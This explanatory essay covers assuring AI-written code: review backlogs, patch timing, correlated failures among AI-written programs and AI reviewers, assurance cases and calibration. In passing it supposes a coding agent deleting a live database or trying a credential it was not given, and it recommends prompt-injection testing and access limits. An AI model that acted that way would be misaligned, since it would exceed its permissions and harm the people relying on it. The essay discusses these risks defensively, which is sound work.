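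With AI-written code, the delay comes from waiting for review. In January 2026, Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers. It found that AI had generated or assisted with 42% of the code they committed. While 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. The practitioner survey found a higher share verifying such code, 89.8%, probably largely because it counted people who do so "often" as well as "always".

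AI-written code also takes longer to check. In Sonar's survey, 38% of respondents said it took more effort to review than a colleague's code. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reported in July 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes and that their review times rose by 91%.

In December 2025, the review company CodeRabbit reviewed 470 changes to open-source projects. It flagged about 10.8 problems per change when an AI had helped write the code, against 6.4 in the others. Some of those flags will have been false alarms, and developers may give AI different kinds of work from what they do themselves. All three companies sell products that such figures help to promote, and the models have improved several times since. The figures are better evidence of strain on review than of today's defect rate.

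Suppose a company's engineers have 20 hours a week for review and each change takes half an hour, so they can review 40 changes a week. If a coding agent raises output by 25%, about the gain Anthropic reports from automatic approval, the number of new changes rises from 40 a week to 50. The queue grows by ten a week, so after ten weeks 100 changes are waiting and a new one waits two and a half weeks for review. If that change fixes a flaw in the login page, the company is exposed for that whole time, even though everyone is working as carefully as before.

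The company can keep up with its 50 changes a week by cutting each review to 24 minutes, but engineers would then read everything a little less carefully, including the payment code. It would do better to skip engineer review for ten of those changes, such as corrections to manuals, and to review security fixes first.

Some organisations have instead demanded more review. In February 2026, responding to a Financial Times report about an outage involving its coding agent Kiro, Amazon blamed badly configured access permissions rather than AI. But it said it had since made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems. The rule covers people as well as agents, which makes sense if the permissions were the problem. The LLVM compiler project requires contributors to read and review AI-written code themselves before asking anyone else to. This protects reviewers' time by putting the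 work on the person who chose to use the AI.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

The case for deploying a fix quickly is that publishing it raises the risk for everyone who hasn't installed it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to learn what was wrong. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google reported in November that attackers are using language models to make this comparison. The harm from waiting can also be harder to reverse, because a company can usually undo a bad patch within hours but can't recall stolen data.

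Waiting can be safer because fast, automatic updates give attackers a way in. If every computer in a company installs a new release within minutes, anyone who steals one publisher's password can run code on all of them. Attackers can also easily fake urgency, as the xz attackers did when they complained that the project was moving too slowly. And hurried fixes may not work. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, says that AI is worse at fixing bugs than at exploiting them, which fits the partial repairs that Mierczuk and colleagues found.

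The argument for speed is convincing for a published flaw in a system that strangers can reach. Most updates are nothing of the kind. They add features or fix minor bugs, the old version works well enough, and a week's wait costs almost nothing. A company should therefore wait by default and make exceptions quickly:

| Update | Reasonable wait |
|---|---|
| A routine release of the decompression library | About a week |
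| A fix for a library flaw under attack, in a backup service that accepts strangers' files | An hour or so on a few machines, then everywhere |
| The same fix, in a photo viewer that opens only its owner's pictures | A few days |
| A new package that the coding agent wants to install | About a week, enforced by the company's package store |
| A security fix that the coding agent wrote | Until an engineer has reviewed it, ahead of all other work |

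The last wait could be too long if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. In that case, the company can switch off the vulnerable feature while the engineer reads the fix, which lowers h without putting unreviewed code into the product.

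## How should different kinds of evidence be combined?

A company deciding whether to use the decompression library may have test results, a review, a build record and perhaps a proof, which it has to combine into one judgement. How much each piece of evidence adds depends largely on whether it would have caught flaws that the others missed.

### Two checks on one library

Suppose one in five libraries of a certain kind has a serious flaw. Tests catch 80% of these flaws, an engineer's review catches 70%, and neither raises false alarms. A library of this kind passes both.

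Out of 1,000 such libraries, 200 have a flaw, and the tests miss 40 of them. If the review's mistakes are independent of the tests' mistakes, the review misses 30% of those 40, which leaves 12. All 800 sound libraries also pass, so 12 of the 812 that pass, or 1.5%, have a flaw.

Now suppose the review still catches 70% of all flaws, but only ones that the tests also catch, perhaps because the same engineer did the review and the tests. Forty of the remaining 840 libraries are still flawed, or 4.8%, so the review has added nothing.

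Bayes' rule gives the same results more directly. The odds of a flaw are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there is none. After two passes,

odds after = odds before × m1 × m2,

where m1 is the first check's miss rate and m2 is the second check's miss rate on the flaws that the first one missed. For the library, the odds are 1/4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.015 if the mistakes are independent, and 1/4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.05 if the review shares all the tests' blind spots. The review's overall miss rate, 30%, doesn't reveal which case applies.

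Real checks also raise false alarms, some far more often than others. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which 12 models reviewed chip-design code. Individual models rejected 2% to 59% of the correct modules, and 11 of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

### Twenty-seven programmers and the same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that people who work separately make independent mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing it. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more.

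Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematics rather than to the specification. Every shared fault they had analysed appeared at both universities, so using two universities didn't help.

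In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs, produced by different combinations of agent, model and programming language. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

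Running three programs and taking the majority answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed. Voting removed most of the individual mistakes but not the shared one, so the trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) report that the choice of model affects how independently programs fail more than the programming language or the wording of the request does. They collected solutions to 224 contest problems from 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the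 expected gain. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values.

### When one model reviews another

The same overlap appears when models review code rather than write it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the originals, found 56 of the errors in a review in a new session. Another Claude review found 8 of the remaining 94, whereas a GPT-5.4 review found 29. The second check therefore missed 91% of the remaining errors (m2) with the same model and 69% with a different one.

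Even GPT-5.4, a different model, was more likely to miss an error if Claude had missed it. It found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude had missed. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as one review by each model, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against its raw output, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Having a different model review code can also make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model solve 116 programming problems. Another model then reviewed each solution and returned a final version, without running any code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests.

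| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs but broke 13 that had worked. The table shows that a reviewer needs to be competent as well as different from the model that wrote the code. A company could limit the harm by letting the reviewer report problems but not change the code. Newer models have since replaced the two tested here, so the table doesn't help a company choose which to buy.

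More competent models may be less independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. As models improve, switching to a different model may therefore add less independence than it used to.

A company has more control over what the reviewer sees. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked models to write tests for tasks where a model's own code had a hard-to-find fault. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone caught 25%. The likely reason, given in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), is that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself.

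The company should therefore have testers write the tests for its coding agent's work from the engineer's request, before seeing any code. Writing specifications in different formal languages also helps a little. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), two wrong specifications had the same meaning 25% of the time when both were in the same formal language, and 22% of the time when they were in different ones. On a second set of problems, the share fell from 10% to 6%.

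### Assurance cases

Tests and a review of a library's code support one claim. A decision to use the library rests on several claims, and evidence for one can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller ones, links each of those to evidence, and states the assumptions behind each step.

Suppose the main claim is that no file can make the library corrupt the memory of the company's backup service. The first doubt in this table comes from the example above, and the rest are invented.

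| Smaller claim | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The source code has no serious flaw | Tests and an independent review | 1.5% |
| The installed file came from that source | A rebuild that matched | 0.5% |
| The service calls the library correctly | One engineer's reading of the code | 5% |

All three claims must hold. The chance that at least one is false is at most 7%, the sum of the doubts about each, even if those doubts are related. Perfect evidence about the build would lower this limit only to 6.5%.

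Before doing any arithmetic, reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might fail. For example, the backup service might load an older copy of the library from another folder. The company has to answer each defeater with evidence or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

### Should an assurance case have numbers?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined a dozen methods and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

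Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs of such examples and got absurd answers. In one case, the argument depended on a complete list of hazards. When they cut confidence in that list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Averaging has a similar weakness. If an argument covers 20 hazards, with 99% confidence about 19 of them and 10% about the last, the average is still 95%.

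Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that people should check an argument's logic before calculating confidence in it. Reviewers would reject an argument with a hopeless hazard list before doing any calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby's method also multiplies by confidence in the list, so the figure of 0.01% would reduce confidence in safety to almost nothing.

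The new method handles those counterexamples but has other problems. When two independent checks support the same claim, it multiplies the doubts that remain after each. For the library, the doubt is 4.8% after the tests alone and 7.0% after the review alone, so the method gives 0.3%, while Bayes' rule gives 1.5%. The method's figure is too low because both doubts already include the starting belief that 80% of such libraries are sound, and multiplying them counts that belief twice.

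In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence and a second method gives 90%. Together they would give 99.5% if they were independent, but the assessors are only 90% sure that they are, which lowers the final figure to 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, although the second method found nothing wrong. The tests would still justify 95% even if the two methods were not independent.

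The numbers are more useful for comparisons. Whether the third doubt in the backup example is 5% or 3%, the company should look next at how the service calls the library. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses numbers partly to rank which doubts to tackle first in an argument about whether criminals could misuse an advanced model for cyberattacks. It says such comparisons should help even if the overall probability means little.

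### Choosing the worst starting belief

People rarely have evidence for a complete prior belief. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the part they can justify, then use the worst result given by any prior belief consistent with that part (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

Suppose a developer is 80% sure that the library handles all ordinary files correctly. If it doesn't, the developer has no idea how often it fails. The library then passes 1,000 independent tests, and the developer wants to know the chance that it will handle the next 1,000 files. If its failure rate when flawed is x, that chance is

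(0.8 + 0.2(1 − x)^2000) / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − x)^1000).

| Failure rate if the library is flawed | Chance of 1,000 more files without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,300 | 94.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% |

The worst case is a failure rate of about 1 in 1,300, which is low enough to escape the tests fairly often and high enough to cause trouble soon. A flaw that affects one file in 100 would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and one that affects one file in a million will probably stay hidden for the next 1,000 files too. The 94.4% figure holds even in the worst case, so the developer can claim it without knowing anything about x.

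The result is conservative only about what the developer did not specify. If the 80% is too high, so is the 94.4%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that the worst-case starting belief changes with the question, so it must be worked out again for each one. They also cite earlier work in which slight correlation between the tests changed the results significantly.

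### When the argument itself is wrong

An expert's estimate of a tiny risk assumes that the calculation behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the theory, model or arithmetic may be wrong, and that the chance of such a mistake can be far larger than the stated risk. They apply this argument to estimates of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a catastrophe.

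If c is the chance that the argument is correct, the overall risk is

c × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − c) × (risk if it is not).

Suppose a supplier uses a formal proof to argue that the library has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting memory this year. The company thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious gap, such as a wrong specification, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, or 500,000 times the supplier's figure. A 1% chance isn't unduly pessimistic, given that 11 of the 62 instructions in the "verified" SP1 processor lacked a complete, correct proof.

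Improving the supplier's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total. If having someone else check the specification and the model cut the chance of a gap to 0.1%, the total would fall by about 90%. Limiting the harm if the proof is wrong would have the same effect if it cut the 5% to 0.5%, for example by running the library in a sandbox.

### Checking whether confidence matches results

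People can test their own judgement by writing down how sure they are before they know the outcome. The claim has to be precise. For the coding agent, an engineer might estimate the chance that a patch will need no correction within 60 days.

The Brier score measures how far such forecasts are from what happened. It is the average squared difference between the stated chance that the patch was sound and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patch was sound and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are five invented cases.

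| Patch | Stated chance that it is sound | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake | 95% | Sound | 0.0025 |
| Repair the login test | 90% | Sound | 0.01 |
| Speed up a search | 90% | Faulty | 0.81 |
| Update a library | 70% | Sound | 0.09 |
| Change payment rounding | 40% | Faulty | 0.16 |

The squared errors add up to 1.0725, three-quarters of which comes from one confident mistake. Dividing by the five patches gives a score of 0.21. An engineer who knew only that three of the five were sound, and so gave each patch a 60% chance, would have done slightly worse, scoring 0.24.

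Five cases are far too few to judge an engineer's calibration. Even when a perfectly calibrated engineer rates 100 patches as 90% likely to be sound, the number that turn out sound will often be anywhere from 84 to 96. The company should also follow up on some of the patches its engineers rejected, perhaps by having a second engineer test them. Otherwise it won't learn how many of those were sound.

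Knight and Leveson collected programmers' estimates of how reliable their own programs were. Of the 21 programmers who gave estimates, 15 gave figures between 75% and 98%, yet even the worst of the 27 programs was right 99% of the time. Most of the programmers therefore underestimated their programs' reliability, although some may instead have been estimating the chance that their program had no faults at all.

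### Why this fails for rare disasters

Suppose an agent deletes a live database on one task in 10,000. One engineer estimates this chance correctly, and another estimates it at one in a million. There is a 90% chance that no deletion happens over 1,000 tasks, in which case the second engineer gets the better Brier score. If a deletion costs $1,000,000, the first engineer's estimate implies an average loss of $100 per task, and the second's implies $1. The company could therefore make a costly decision by trusting the engineer with the better score.

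Multiplying failure rates doesn't avoid this problem. Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 attempts would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. Checking whether two safeguards fail together that rarely would take about as many trials as measuring the rate directly.

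The company can instead record milder events that may come before a disaster, such as an agent trying to use a credential it wasn't given. These happen often enough for engineers to forecast them and check their forecasts. A good record on mild events is only indirect evidence about severe ones, which may have different causes. For severe events, the company should rely more on limits that hold however the agent behaves, such as denying it access to the database.

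### Where to spend the next hour

The value of another check depends on how many of the remaining flaws it would find. Suppose a model has reviewed the library and found nothing, leaving a 4.8% chance of a serious flaw that would cost $100,000. The first two rates below come from Song's experiment, and the third assumes an engineer who catches 70% of flaws independently of the model.

| Next check | Share of remaining flaws it finds | Average loss avoided |
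|---|---|---|
| Another review by the same model | 9% | $400 |
| A review by a different model | 31% | $1,500 |
| A review by the engineer | 70% | $3,400 |

If an AI review costs a few dollars and the engineer's costs $800, it makes sense to start with the review by the different model. The engineer's review would then avoid about $2,300 of the remaining loss, so it is still worth doing. For a photo viewer in which a flaw would cost $10,000, the engineer's review would avoid only $230, so the company should skip it.

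A company can measure these shares on its own code by planting known flaws in a test copy. If it plants 50, the tests miss 10, and the review finds three of those 10, the review's m2 is 70%. A library that passes both checks then has a 3.4% chance of a flaw, compared with 1.5% if m2 were 30%. Ten missed flaws give only a rough estimate, since the review's true rate of finding flaws that the tests miss could be from 7% to 65%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. Even so, a review that finds none of the 10 is a good candidate for replacement.

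### When confidence should fall again

New evidence can quickly reduce confidence. Suppose the library has passed both checks, and then a user reports a crash that nobody can explain. If half of flawed libraries and 2% of sound ones get such a report in a year, the report multiplies the odds of a flaw by 25. The chance of a flaw rises from 1.5% to 27%. If the review had shared the tests' blind spots, the chance would have risen from 4.8% to 56%.

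Other events leave the old evidence true but make it less relevant. A company should decide in advance which events will trigger a new assessment, because once people depend on an agent, they will find reasons to keep it running.

| Event | What the old evidence no longer covers | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the agent's model | How often the agent fails, and how far its mistakes overlap with the reviewer's | Require an engineer's approval again and repeat the tests |
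| The agent gets a new permission | Anything it can do with that permission, including a larger possible loss | Recalculate the acceptable failure rate and try the permission on a copy |
| The agent starts to read material from strangers | How it responds to attacks | Test it with prompt injections first |
| An incident or near miss | Any estimate that made the event look almost impossible | Withdraw the permission involved and find out which checks missed the problem |
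| Someone finds a flaw in a checking tool | Everything that only this tool had approved | Check the most important items again with a different tool |

The parts of a company's system can also become less independent without any of them getting worse. If the company switches its reviewer to the model that writes its code, the writer and reviewer may each score higher than before on their own tests but together may miss more flaws. The company should plant flaws again after any such change, even if the new reviewer has a better record.
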